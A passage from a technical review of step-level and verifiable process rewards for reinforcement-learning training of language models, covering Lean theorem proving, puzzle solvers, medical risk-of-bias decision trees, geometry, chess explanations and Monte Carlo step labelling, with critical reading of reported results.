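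It does help when all four proofs fail, a case in which the model learns nothing from plain GRPO. Tactics before the first error get a reward of −0.05 and those from the error onward get −0.1, so the model gets some information from theorems it can't yet prove. However, every tactic reward in such a group is negative, even for valid tactics.

When a proof runs out of time, Kim and Yun set both its outcome reward and its tactic rewards to zero. If the success rate is still subtracted, each of the proof's tactics gets −0.25 in the example, a milder penalty than the −0.30 for a valid tactic in a proof that Lean has rejected.

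The first-error rule is easier to justify here than in ordinary text. These models can't go back and repair a proof, so a single error makes the attempt fail, and Kim and Yun argue that everything after it builds on an invalid start. The argument is weaker when a proof splits into independent goals. A mistake in the base case of an induction doesn't affect the inductive step, but the rule penalizes correct tactics in that step because they come later in the file.

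Kim and Yun also relate their rewards to potential-based shaping, a theory of how to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best, but they don't claim that their own method guarantees this.

### How large the gains are

The researchers tested the models on MiniF2F, a set of formalized school competition problems, and ProofNet, which comes from undergraduate textbooks. The scores below are for STP-Lean and show the percentage of problems for which Lean accepted at least one of 64 proofs, with standard deviations.

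| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Tactic reward only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 |
| **Outcome and tactic rewards** | **59.2 ± 0.5** | **19.0 ± 0.3** |
| Without the first-error rule | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| Without subtracting the success rate | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| Same penalty (−0.1) before and after the error | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
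| Larger penalty (−0.5) from the error onward | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.8 |
| Tactic credit on all tokens | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| Tactic credit on the last token | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |
| Tactic credit on the first token and uncertain tokens | 57.1 ± 0.5 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |
| Credit that also counts later rewards | 57.5 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |

The full method gained 2.5 points on MiniF2F, compared with 1.2 for outcome rewards alone. The tactic rewards therefore added 1.3 points, or about three of the test's 244 problems. This difference is less than twice its standard deviation, if the two scores vary independently. On ProofNet, the full method scored 18.6% with 32 samples, compared with 17.4% for outcome rewards alone and 17.2% for the starting model. With 64 samples, no version beat the starting model.

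DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 gained less. At 64 samples, it scored 57.8 ± 0.4 on MiniF2F with both rewards and 57.4 ± 0.4 with outcome rewards. On ProofNet, the scores were 18.5 ± 0.3 and 17.6 ± 0.8, respectively. Across both models, both test sets and both sample sizes, the full method beat outcome rewards in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. This is encouraging, but the eight comparisons come from only two starting models. Kim and Yun took every result from a final checkpoint, so the spreads probably reflect repeated sampling from one trained model, and results could vary more across repeated training runs.

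A small real gain seems likely on this evidence, but it is much less clear whether it comes from Lean's verdicts on individual tactics. In the version with the same penalty before and after the error, those verdicts have no effect, because every tactic in a failed proof gets −0.1. That version still scored 58.7% on MiniF2F, and with 32 samples it scored 57.7%, against 57.1% for the full method. On ProofNet it did about a point worse at both sample sizes, or roughly two problems out of 186. Locating the error may have helped on ProofNet, but it made no measurable difference on MiniF2F.

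Which tokens receive the credit seems to matter more. When Kim and Yun spread the tactic credit over all tokens, the MiniF2F score fell to 57.8%, about the same as with outcome rewards alone. Much of the gain may therefore come from putting extra weight on the token that selects a tactic, and a developer could do that without checking the tactic.

The tactic reward alone did not change performance on MiniF2F. Kim and Yun say it lacks a global objective and makes training settle too early, although the reward as they define it still depends on whether the whole proof succeeds. They call the loss from removing the first-error rule significant, but on MiniF2F it was 1.0 point, with spreads of 0.7 and 0.5.

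They also tried time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds for checking. Five seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer. Fifteen gave the best balance, and limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. They attribute this to a tight limit favouring short, conventional proofs, which are less likely to contain errors. If so, the time limit also affects which kinds of proof are rewarded.

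Sorting and scoring the tactics adds almost no computation, because Lean has to check every proof anyway. Kim and Yun didn't compare the method with a PRM because they knew of no large set of Lean proofs with step labels to train one on.

### Rewarding progress through the proof

Since Lean also records the goals that remain after each tactic, a reward could try to measure progress as well as validity. Ji and colleagues tested this in July 2025. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for success or failure only, which raised its MiniF2F score at 32 samples from 63.1% to 68.4%. They then tried adding one of three further rewards:

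- The tactic-count reward used the number of tactics in the proof, and brought the score to 69.2%.
- The automation reward favoured powerful tactics such as `ring`, which can replace many manual steps. The score was 68.0%.
- The state-change reward measured how many goals each tactic closed. The score was 67.2%.

The differences range from one to three problems and Ji and colleagues report no spreads, so none of them is strong evidence for or against a particular reward. The tactic-count result is also hard to interpret because they say fewer tactics are better, but their formula adds the count to the reward, which would favour longer proofs.

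The state-change reward has a more basic flaw. For a tactic that starts with $g_{\text{before}}$ goals and leaves $g_{\text{after}}$, it is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

In the proof about the line, `intro x` and `rw [h]` score 0 because each leaves one goal, even though they make the final tactic, `ring`, possible. `ring` scores 1 because it closes the goal. Induction would also score 0 because it turns one goal into two, even when it is the key idea of the proof.

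This result doesn't contradict Kim and Yun's, because the two experiments tested different things. Ji and colleagues added the extra rewards only to successful proofs and combined them into a single number for the whole proof, so the model got no information about where a failed proof went wrong. Their experiment shows that these measures of a good proof added little to a reward based on success or failure, but it didn't test whether locating errors helps.

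In *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving*, Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues (2025) had come closer to rewarding single decisions. They started with a model that predicts one tactic at a time and often wasted its search on tactics that Lean rejected. At each state in a human-written proof, the model proposed several tactics and Lean tried them all. Invalid tactics got a negative reward and applicable ones a positive reward, which also depended on the number of goals remaining. GRPO then compared tactics from the same state, so a good tactic wasn't penalized for a later mistake. The researchers report better accuracy and efficiency. But the reward measures only a tactic's immediate result, so it misses benefits that appear later in the proof.

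Ji and colleagues also let the model read Lean's errors, which helped more in their experiments than adding finer rewards. The model writes a proof, reads Lean's error message and tries again. Ordinary reinforcement learning without this feedback raised the same starting model from 63.1% to 65.5%, while training with it gave the 68.4% above. For a stronger starting model, the score stayed at 75.6% without feedback and rose to 76.6% with it.

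### What the leading provers train on

Most of the strongest recent provers whose developers describe their training receive Lean's intermediate results as information, but their reward depends on the finished proof.

In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, the model submits one lemma at a time, Lean checks it, and the system stores the accepted lemmas for later use. The training reward ignores these partial successes and is 1 if Lean verifies a complete proof and −1 otherwise. During training, success on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from roughly 15 to 10. The model thus learned to use Lean's feedback more efficiently without a separate reward for each lemma. The full system solved 88% of PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems.

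A second model in that system drafts an outline of lemmas for the prover to fill in. It also receives a single reward of 1 or −1, which is 1 only if the outline has at least three lemmas, a structure that Lean accepts and a score of at least 0.7 from a language-model judge. The earlier *Seed-Prover* (2025) used a reward of 1 for a proved theorem and 0 otherwise, with a formatting penalty that encouraged the model to write lemmas first.

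*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), an open model with 560 billion parameters from the Chinese company Meituan, is also trained on outcomes. It adds checks to catch proofs that change the theorem or introduce their own axioms. The model solved 97.1% of MiniF2F with 72 attempts per problem, compared with 59.2% in Kim and Yun's experiment, though it is 80 times the size of their models.

Provers can also be rewarded for parts of a proof. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls pass or fail on the whole proof the primary reward in this field, but it also describes a prover that gets a separate verdict on each subgoal. A subgoal is a larger step than a tactic, and a successful verdict means the model has finished part of the proof.

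AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system described by Hubert and colleagues, gives each tactic a reward of −1 rather than rewarding it for being valid, so the shortest proof gets the best return. If a tactic splits the goal into branches that need three and five more tactics, the return is −6, because only the splitting tactic and the longer branch count. AlphaProof also trains a network to predict this return from any state, which gives it an estimate of how much work remains. *NanoProof* (2026), an open prover, uses a similar reward, equal to the negative of the proof tree's depth. Its search runs each proposed tactic in Lean and discards invalid ones immediately, so it doesn't need a separate penalty for errors.

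Kim and Yun's method would need changes to work in the newer systems. Their models wrote at most 1,024 tokens of pure Lean, while *Seed-Prover 1.5* allows 64,000 tokens of reasoning and up to 28 tool calls. The assumption behind the first-error rule also fails when a model can read an error and fix it. Kim and Yun leave open how to design fine-grained rewards for long reasoning.

Competition results are no longer much help in judging which reward is better. According to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the best system on PutnamBench had solved 668 of 672 problems in January 2026, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* had solved 581. By the end of September, *Numina Fuse* (2026) listed five systems that had solved all 672. One of them, Lwin's, uses the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5 with no additional prover training. It solved the problems at an average cost of $4.72 each, with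 a median of seven Lean checks before the accepted proof.

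## Checking steps with solvers, written rules and known intermediate answers

Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. In a small task with fixed rules, a solver can also compute which moves lead to a solution. Where no solver exists, developers can sometimes check steps against an official rulebook or intermediate answers they worked out in advance.

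### Rewarding the best available move

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three puzzles and had a solver check each move. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them. In Sudoku, the player fills a grid with digits so that none repeats in a row, column or box. In Minesweeper, the player opens squares, and each opened square shows how many of its neighbours hold a mine.

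At each state $s$, the solver finds the set of moves that are equally good by its own criterion. The model's move $a$ then gets the reward

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a \text{ is in the solver's set} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is legal but outside the set} \\ -1 & \text{if } a \text{ is illegal or unreadable} \end{cases}$$

Each game has its own solver:

- **Sokoban:** Breadth-first search tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on until it reaches a solution. If the shortest solution takes 12 moves, the set contains every move that leaves a position solvable in 11.
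- **Sudoku:** The solver has the puzzle's unique solution. Its set contains the correct digits for cells where only one digit is still possible. If there are no such cells, it uses the cells with the fewest possibilities. A wrong digit gets −1, and a correct digit in any other cell gets 0.
- **Minesweeper:** The solver considers every arrangement of mines that fits the visible numbers and the total number of mines, and computes the probability of a mine in each square. It prefers squares that are certainly safe and flags on squares that certainly hold a mine. If there are none, it picks the squares with the lowest probability.

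This test is stricter than checking whether a solution is still possible, because a move must be among the best to get +1. All other legal moves get 0, so in Sokoban a harmless detour gets the same reward as a push that permanently traps a box in a corner.

### One Minesweeper decision

Yuan and colleagues used boards of 25 squares with five mines. A board of eight squares with two mines is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, the player has opened the two squares in the top row, and the other six are closed.

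| 1 | 1 |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| C | D |
| E | F |

Each opened square touches only A and B among the closed ones, so exactly one of those two holds a mine. The other mine is in C, D, E or F. That gives 2 × 4 = 8 possible arrangements. A has a mine in four of them (a probability of 50%), and C has a mine in two (25%). No square is certain to be safe, so the solver's set consists of C, D, E and F.

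The model writes four separate responses to this board, each with reasoning and one move. Suppose the first three choose C, E and A, and the fourth contains no readable move. The rewards are +1, +1, 0 and −1, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives +0.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. The method rescales these values across the training batch and applies each one to every token of its response. If all four rewards were equal, the method would discard the group.

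The program then plays C or E at random, since they tie for the highest reward. The next four responses start from the resulting board. All four responses to the first board still count in training, including the three whose moves the program didn't play.

If the program plays C and hits the mine, the game is lost, but the response containing that move keeps its positive value. The solver uses only the information available to the player, so the reward depends on the quality of the decision rather than luck. An outcome reward could penalize that response along with every other move in the lost game.

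However, the check covers only the move, so if the model picks C for a bad reason, its reasoning gets the same credit as a correct calculation.

### Results in the three games

Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model on each game and compared their method against GRPO with a reward for winning and against VinePPO, which estimates the value of each state by finishing the game several times from it. The table gives the percentage of games won, averaged over five runs of 100 games. The trained models played without the solver's help.

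| | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GRPO | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| VinePPO | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| **Solver-based step rewards** | **28.4** | **80.6** | **32.6** |
| The solver itself | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.6 |

Even the solver loses about a fifth of Minesweeper games because some boards force a guess. But the trained model won fewer than half as many games as the solver, and it solved fewer than a third of the Sokoban puzzles.

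A plausible reason for VinePPO's poor result is that three attempts per state reveal little about which moves were good when the model almost never solves a Sudoku, because it will usually fail from every state. But GRPO had the same difficulty and still reached 29.0%, so this can't be the whole reason.

The differences from GRPO are much larger than the variation between test runs, which had standard deviations of up to about 5 points. But those runs all tested the same trained models, and results could vary more if training were repeated. The methods also used different amounts of computation. GRPO played 32 puzzles eight times each, while the solver-based method played 64 puzzles with four responses at every state. Both produced 256 responses for the first move, but the totals for later moves were not matched.

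Running the solvers took little time. The Sokoban search averaged 98 milliseconds per move, or about 1.1 seconds per training update, and the other two solvers took less than half a millisecond per move. Playing the game out repeatedly from each state would require many more model responses.

A simpler version of the method, without the four-way comparison or the choice of the best move, won 22.6% of Sokoban games. The step rewards therefore seem to account for most of the improvement over GRPO's 12.2%. Adding both features raised the win rate to 28.4%, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test them separately. Playing the best of four moves during training takes the model to better positions than it would reach alone, which helps exploration but gives it less practice with positions that result from its own mistakes.

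Yuan and colleagues also leave out a more basic comparison, with a model trained to imitate the best moves a solver finds, so it is unclear how much reinforcement learning adds. They show that, for a simplified version of their reward, the first update in each round is the same as training the model to imitate those of its own moves that the solver approves. The full method differs from imitation because it also penalizes bad moves and lets the model find its own reasoning for good ones.

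### When the solver is wrong

Yuan and colleagues also tested the effect of unreliable solver verdicts by randomly swapping the +1 and 0 rewards for a given share of legal moves in Sokoban. The success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6% with 20% of the verdicts swapped, and to 16.8% with 40%. The difference between the two lower rates is within the spread of the test runs.

Random errors weaken a reward without reversing it, as long as fewer than half the verdicts are wrong. If the error rate is $p$, a best move earns $1-p$ on average and another legal move earns $p$, which leaves an average difference of

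$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

The difference is 0.6 at an error rate of 20% and 0.2 at 40%, so good moves still score higher on average. An error that always favours the same bad move would not average out.

An earlier version of the research used tic-tac-toe instead of Sokoban, with a solver that estimated the best move by playing out possible continuations. On the project page for that version, Yuan and colleagues report that a weak solver with only 100 simulated continuations made the model worse at the game and at other tasks, while stronger solvers helped.

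The earlier results also suggest that how much step rewards help depends on the training set-up. In the earlier version, which lacked the choice among four moves at each state, the Sudoku win rate was 56.3% with step rewards and 48.4% with outcome rewards, a much smaller gap than in the later version. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the difference in gaps can't be attributed to that feature alone.

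### Transfer to other tasks

Few people need a language model to play Minesweeper, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether training on the games helps with anything else. They trained a base version of the model on mathematics problems, either alone or together with all three games. On seven tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, the average scores were:

- 29.5% before training
- 49.3% after mathematics alone
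- 51.3% after mathematics and games with outcome rewards
- 52.8% after mathematics and games with step rewards

Mathematics training therefore produced most of the improvement, and step rewards added about 1.4 points over outcome rewards. Their largest gains were on the 2024 AIME competition (22.5% against 17.7%) and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (58.1% against 54.2%), which the researchers ran only once. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, outcome rewards scored 2 points higher.

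The researchers also tested two simulated environments in which the model has to act. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, success rose from 11.0% with outcome rewards to 16.1% with step rewards. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the score for partly meeting a request rose from 32.8 to 42.0, but the model still bought exactly the right product in only 1.3% of tasks, compared with 0.6% for outcome rewards.

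### Can anyone check an agent's intermediate steps?

Zhang's survey of credit assignment, first published in April 2026, argues that checking intermediate states is "rarely possible" for agents that use tools. Whether a search query is useful depends on what the search returns, and whether a link is worth following depends on where it leads. Generated code can be tested only by running it. Whether to ask a user for clarification is partly a matter of opinion.

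The first three examples are weaker than they look, because the software can compute a training reward after the action, once the search has returned or the code has run. Deciding whether the result helped with the task is harder. For instance, a query may return an accurate page that has nothing to do with the user's question.

In the puzzles, a solver can answer that harder question because the rules are fixed and there are few enough possible positions to search. The same is true of some real tasks, but probably not of most web browsing or office work. Zhang's claim is therefore reasonable for common agent tasks, but too broad for agents in general. The survey itself describes a method by Wei and colleagues that uses exact checks for turns such as code execution and a language-model judge for planning and communication. Its July 2026 update also includes the solver-based method.

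Yuan and colleagues tried to extend their method to a less structured task, τ²-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent. No solver can list the best replies to a customer, so they used a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which proposed three actions at each turn. A tool call by the model being trained got +1 if it exactly matched one of these actions once the format was standardized. A separate language model judged whether its messages to the customer meant the same as those DeepSeek proposed.

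The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on tasks not used in training. The model, Qwen3-8B, trained on airline and retail tasks but not on telecom.

| | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.1 | 41.5 | 20.2 |
| GRPO | 34.8 | 43.4 | 13.5 |
| **Expert-based step rewards** | **46.4** | **55.3** | **22.5** |

The step-trained model had eight more successes than GRPO in 69 attempts on airline tasks, and about 19 more in 159 attempts on retail tasks. On telecom tasks, it succeeded in slightly more attempts than the starting model, but it solved 4.4% of tasks in all three attempts, compared with 7.0% for the starting model.

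Unlike an ordinary judge, the expert could see the customer's hidden situation, the evaluation criteria and a list of actions that would resolve the case. The researchers also trained only on tasks that the expert had solved four times out of four. The experiment shows that step rewards can work in a conversation when someone has already written down how the case should end, but not that they would work if the expert had to find the solution itself.

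### Following an official decision tree

Some professional judgements already have written rules for making them. A systematic review in medicine combines the results of many studies on one question, and the reviewers must rate each study's risk of bias. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) used these ratings to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The ratings cover nine possible sources of bias, and the model must answer a fixed series of questions about each.

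For randomization, the model reads the published study and answers four questions. A decision tree then assigns the rating based on the first answer in the table that applies.

| Question | Deciding answer | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Does the study report how it assigned patients to groups? | No | Moderate |
| Was the method truly random? | No | High |
| Could anyone predict the assignments? | Yes | Moderate |
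| Is an imbalance between the groups likely? | Yes | High |
| None of the above applies | | Low |

One example in the data is a 2015 trial of stem-cell transplants for Crohn disease. A computer generated the random sequence, nobody enrolling patients could predict it, and the groups were similar at the start, so the risk of bias from randomization is rated low.

The model names each question before answering it, so a program can read both. The total reward for a trace of $T$ steps is

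$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w_t^{n}\,s_t^{n} + w_t^{l}\,s_t^{l}\right) + r_{\text{label}}$$

Here $s_t^{n}$ scores whether the model asked the right question at step $t$, and $s_t^{l}$ scores whether its answer matches the stored one. The weights $w$ are fixed in advance, and $r_{\text{label}}$ rewards the correct final rating. If all the weights and the final reward were 1, a trace with four right questions, three right answers and the right rating would earn 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 out of 9. GRPO receives only this total for the whole trace, so it gives the wrong answer the same advantage as the right ones.

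Pronesti and colleagues prove that, on average, sound traces receive a positive advantage and unsound ones a negative one. The proof assumes that sound traces earn a higher average reward, and most of the result follows directly from that assumption. The proof doesn't establish that the stored answers are right.

Those answers came from a language model. Published reviews supplied 2,946 pairs of a study and its rating, and an existing benchmark supplied another 774. Answers to the individual questions were not available, so the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B each study and its correct rating and asked for answers that would justify the rating. The check is therefore an exact comparison with a model's judgement.

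Different answers can lead to the same rating. In the decision tree above, a moderate rating could mean that the study didn't report its method or that someone could predict the assignments, so Llama could choose the wrong reason and still reach the right rating. Two master's students in language processing checked 20 of the traces and judged 96.7% of the answers correct. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the checkers weren't specialists in medical evidence.

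### What the rule-based rewards achieved

The main test set, CochraneForest, has 1,846 study-and-rating pairs and comes from the same family of medical reviews as most of the training data. The table gives accuracy and macro-F1, which counts each of the three ratings equally even if one is much more common.

| Reward | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.9 | 31.6 |
| Right questions only | 34.4 | 32.3 |
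| Right questions and answers | 40.2 | 35.3 |
| Final rating only | 81.5 | 70.2 |
| Final rating and right questions | 83.1 | 71.8 |
| **Final rating, right questions and answers** | **87.9** | **76.7** |
| Final rating and MedPRM | 76.8 | 53.4 |
| Final rating and a prompted judge | 78.2 | 56.1 |

Adding step rewards to the outcome reward raised accuracy by 6.4 points, but step rewards alone reached only 40.2%. That is surprisingly low, because correct answers to all the questions should lead directly to the correct rating. The model must have answered some questions incorrectly or failed to follow the decision tree at the end. A program could prevent the second error by computing the rating from the model's answers, but Pronesti and colleagues didn't try this.

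The researchers did measure how often the fully trained model's rating agreed with its own answers, and found agreement in 89.5% of cases, against 50.7% for the best untrained model in the comparison. However, their figures contradict each other. By their formula, 75.0% of all cases were both consistent and correct. Even if the rating was right in all of the 10.5% of cases that were inconsistent, total accuracy would be 85.5%, below the 87.9% they report for the same model and test set.

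The last two rows of the table use learned judges for the steps. One is MedPRM, a process reward model trained on general medical reasoning, and the other is an OpenAI language model prompted to score each step. Both scored below the 81.5% for the final rating alone, and the macro-F1 scores fell by more than 14 points. Pronesti and colleagues' own results therefore contradict their claim that such judges substantially improve on outcome-only training.

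In these results, an unreliable step reward was worse than no step reward. But neither judge was trained for risk-of-bias questions, so the comparison doesn't show how a PRM trained on the same step labels would perform. Comparing against such a PRM would be a fairer test of whether exact matching is better than prediction.

The gains were smaller on two other test sets. Adding step rewards to GRPO raised accuracy from 63.1% to 65.2% on a second set from Cochrane reviews, and from 56.8% to 60.7% on reviews from elsewhere. With another training algorithm, DAPO, the improvements were 0.5 and 1.3 points. All the comparisons favour step rewards, so they probably help, but the 6.4-point gain may overstate the benefit on unfamiliar studies.

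### Turning a geometry proof into numerical questions

A developer who has a complete solution can ask for its intermediate results as well as its final answer. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Milestones over Outcome* with school-style geometry problems that include a diagram. They used a program that generates problems with formally checked proofs, then turned each statement in a proof into a question with a numerical answer. For example, the statement that segments AB and CD are equally long becomes a request for the ratio |AB|/|CD|, which is 1.

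The model receives the problem and the list of questions, with the original problem as the last one. The reward is the share it answers correctly:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_t = y_t]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the model's answer $\hat{y}_t$ equals the known answer $y_t$ and 0 otherwise. A trace with eight of ten answers right gets a reward of 0.8 even if the final one is wrong. GRPO can therefore train the model on problems it never fully solves, because some failed traces get higher rewards than others. As with the medical ratings, every token in a trace still gets the same advantage.

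Existing models often answered the final question correctly despite getting at least one intermediate question wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 88.7% of the intermediate and final questions correctly on average. It answered the final question correctly in 82.8% of problems, but answered every question correctly in only 44.5%.

Chen and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, on only 256 problems. They report a 9.7-point gain in geometry for the larger model, but this gain is relative to the untrained model and includes three measures of intermediate answers, which the reward targets directly. The table leaves out those measures and averages final-answer accuracy over six other sets of geometry problems. The mathematics columns average scores on two general test sets.

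| Reward | Geometry, 7B | Mathematics, 7B | Geometry, 3B | Mathematics, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.5 | 42.9 | 39.1 | 43.0 |
| Final answer only | 43.4 | 46.3 | 41.0 | 44.0 |
| 1 if every answer is right, otherwise 0 | 42.1 | 49.7 | 40.2 | 41.8 |
| **Share of answers right** | **49.6** | **50.9** | **43.0** | **47.0** |

Partial credit gave the best average in each column. The all-or-nothing reward, which gives no credit if any step is wrong, did worse in geometry than a reward for the final answer alone, probably because so few traces earned it.

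In geometry, the advantage over final-answer training is 6.2 points for the larger model, but it falls to 4.1 points without one test set, on which training on final answers lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 42.6%. The final-answer models of both sizes have identical scores on all three measures from the researchers' own test set and on two other tests. This may be a copying error, so at least one of the baselines is uncertain.

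In another experiment, Chen and colleagues hid some of the intermediate questions during training. Average accuracy fell from 37.0% with all the questions to 33.5% with only the last one. But on a general reasoning test, the model did best with 30% of the questions hidden.

Known answers can also be easy to guess. Every statement that two segments are equal becomes a ratio of 1, so a model could learn to answer 1 without proving anything. The larger model's intermediate answers improved greatly after training. It answered 87.7% of the questions correctly, but got all of them right in only 15.2% of problems.

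### Checking claims about a chess position

In chess, no solver can find the best move in every position, but strong programs can estimate it. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) used a network trained on chess to score each move a language model chose. These graded rewards often worked better than a simple reward for the right move. But every model stopped improving far below expert level, apparently because they had learned too little about chess before reinforcement learning.

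A chess move can be good even if the explanation for it is nonsense. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore also rewarded the individual claims in the explanation. They first fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 artificial explanations in a fixed format. Each explanation covers several candidate moves, with claims about things such as which piece a move captures, whether it gives check and how likely the player is to win afterwards. A simple program can find these claims and check them against the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a leading chess program.

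For numerical claims, the reward falls gradually with the size of the error. A claimed chance of winning gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure and none if it is more than 10 points away. In between, an error of $d$ points earns

$$r = 1 - \frac{d - 0.1}{10 - 0.1}$$

If the model estimates the chance of winning at 84% and Stockfish estimates it at 87%, the error is 3 percentage points and the reward is about 0.71. Another check, which needs no chess program, tests whether the model chose the move it had given the highest chance of winning.

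The total reward combines these scores with rewards for the chosen move and the format. Kim and colleagues change the weights during training so that claims the model still gets wrong count for more. The models learned to recognize checks within about 50 updates, and the weight of the claim about checks soon fell from 14% to 5%. Predicting the best sequence of moves remained difficult, so its weight rose to 24%.

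The table compares the fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning, after training with a reward for the move and after training with rewards for the claims as well. The win-chance error is in percentage points.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Win-chance error | Move agrees with own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 31.0 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 | Reward for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 | 72.1% |
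| Qwen3 | Reward for move and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 34.6 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Reward for the move | 54.1% | 73.2 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | Reward for move and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 | 98.5% |

The claim rewards affected the models' explanations but hardly changed how often the models found the best move. When R1-Distill-Llama was rewarded for the move alone, it contradicted its own analysis in more than two-thirds of positions. Adding the claim rewards almost eliminated these contradictions.

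The measured decline under move-only training comes partly from models leaving claims out, because the evaluation counts a missing chance of winning for a move as an error of 100 points. Omissions are a problem for someone reading the explanation, but they are different from false claims. The tests also measure much the same things that the new reward trains, so some improvement is to be expected.

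Kim and colleagues therefore had three language models rate the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. At equal accuracy, Qwen3's explanations averaged 3.4 with claim rewards and 2.6 with move-only training. The move-only model in this comparison had not first learned the fixed format, so the higher rating for claim rewards may partly reflect better presentation. Even with claim rewards, Qwen3 correctly identified the captured piece and its square in only 62% of the relevant cases.

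The same pattern appeared on grade-school mathematics with a much smaller model. After fine-tuning, rewarding only the final answer gave 76.0% accuracy, and rewarding the intermediate calculations as well gave 76.3%. But the share of correct calculations rose from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of cases where the final answer agreed with the reasoning rose from 62.1% to 88.9%.

Exact comparisons also took less training time than a language-model judge. Kim and colleagues ran Stockfish on the positions in advance, so checking the claims added about 20 seconds to an update of 610 seconds. Rewards from a language-model judge increased training time by about 25%, and other judges rated the resulting explanations lower.

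### Correct steps that are missing from the key

All these methods require someone to write the solver, the rules or the intermediate answers first, and a valid step they leave out may earn nothing. In Sudoku, a player who works out a difficult cell early gets 0 for the correct digit because the solver prioritizes easier cells. In chess, the predicted continuation has to match Stockfish's line, so an equally strong alternative loses credit. The customer-service model gets 0 for a suitable tool call outside the expert's three suggestions.

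When the method compares responses, giving a correct but unlisted step a reward of 0 makes that step less likely if another response gets +1. This does little harm in Sudoku, where filling the easy cells first still leads to the solution. In customer service, it could teach the model to copy the expert's habits when another approach would suit the customer just as well. The problem matters least in the medical task, where reviewers are supposed to follow the prescribed questions and reaching the rating another way would be a mistake.

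## Checking a partial solution by completing it many times

Many mathematics problems come with a known final answer but no solver, rulebook or list of intermediate results. A developer can still check a partial solution by measuring how often it leads to the right answer. The method is to stop the trace at some point, have a model finish it N times from there, and compare only the final answers with the known one. The share that are correct is the completion estimate, which serves as the value of that state:

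$$\hat V(s) = \frac{\text{correct completions from } s}{N}$$

If six of eight completions are right, the state gets a value of 0.75. Nobody has to decide whether any particular step is true, so the method works on ordinary prose as well as equations. Go programs have long evaluated positions similarly, by playing games out to the end. Papers often call the completions rollouts and the method Monte Carlo estimation.

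### Labelling steps without people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used completions to replace the human labellers behind datasets such as PRM800K. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A separate model, the completer, finished each partial solution eight times, and the results could become a label in two ways:

- A hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.
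- A soft label is the share of completions that reach it.

The team labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way, and trained a PRM on the hard labels.

To test the labels, the researchers judged 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four completions per step, the hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Labels based on completions from a 13-billion-parameter model matched 85.0% of the time. Two older methods, which compared each step with reference solutions, matched at most 75.6% of the time.

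Hard labels became less accurate with more than four completions, because one success is enough for a step to pass and each extra attempt gives a bad step another chance. If the completer recovers from a certain mistake 10% of the time, the faulty step passes 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. Soft labels don't have this problem, since the share of successes settles near 10%, and they moved closer to the human labels as N grew. But PRMs trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well, and *Math-Shepherd* used hard labels because they fitted ordinary language-model training software.

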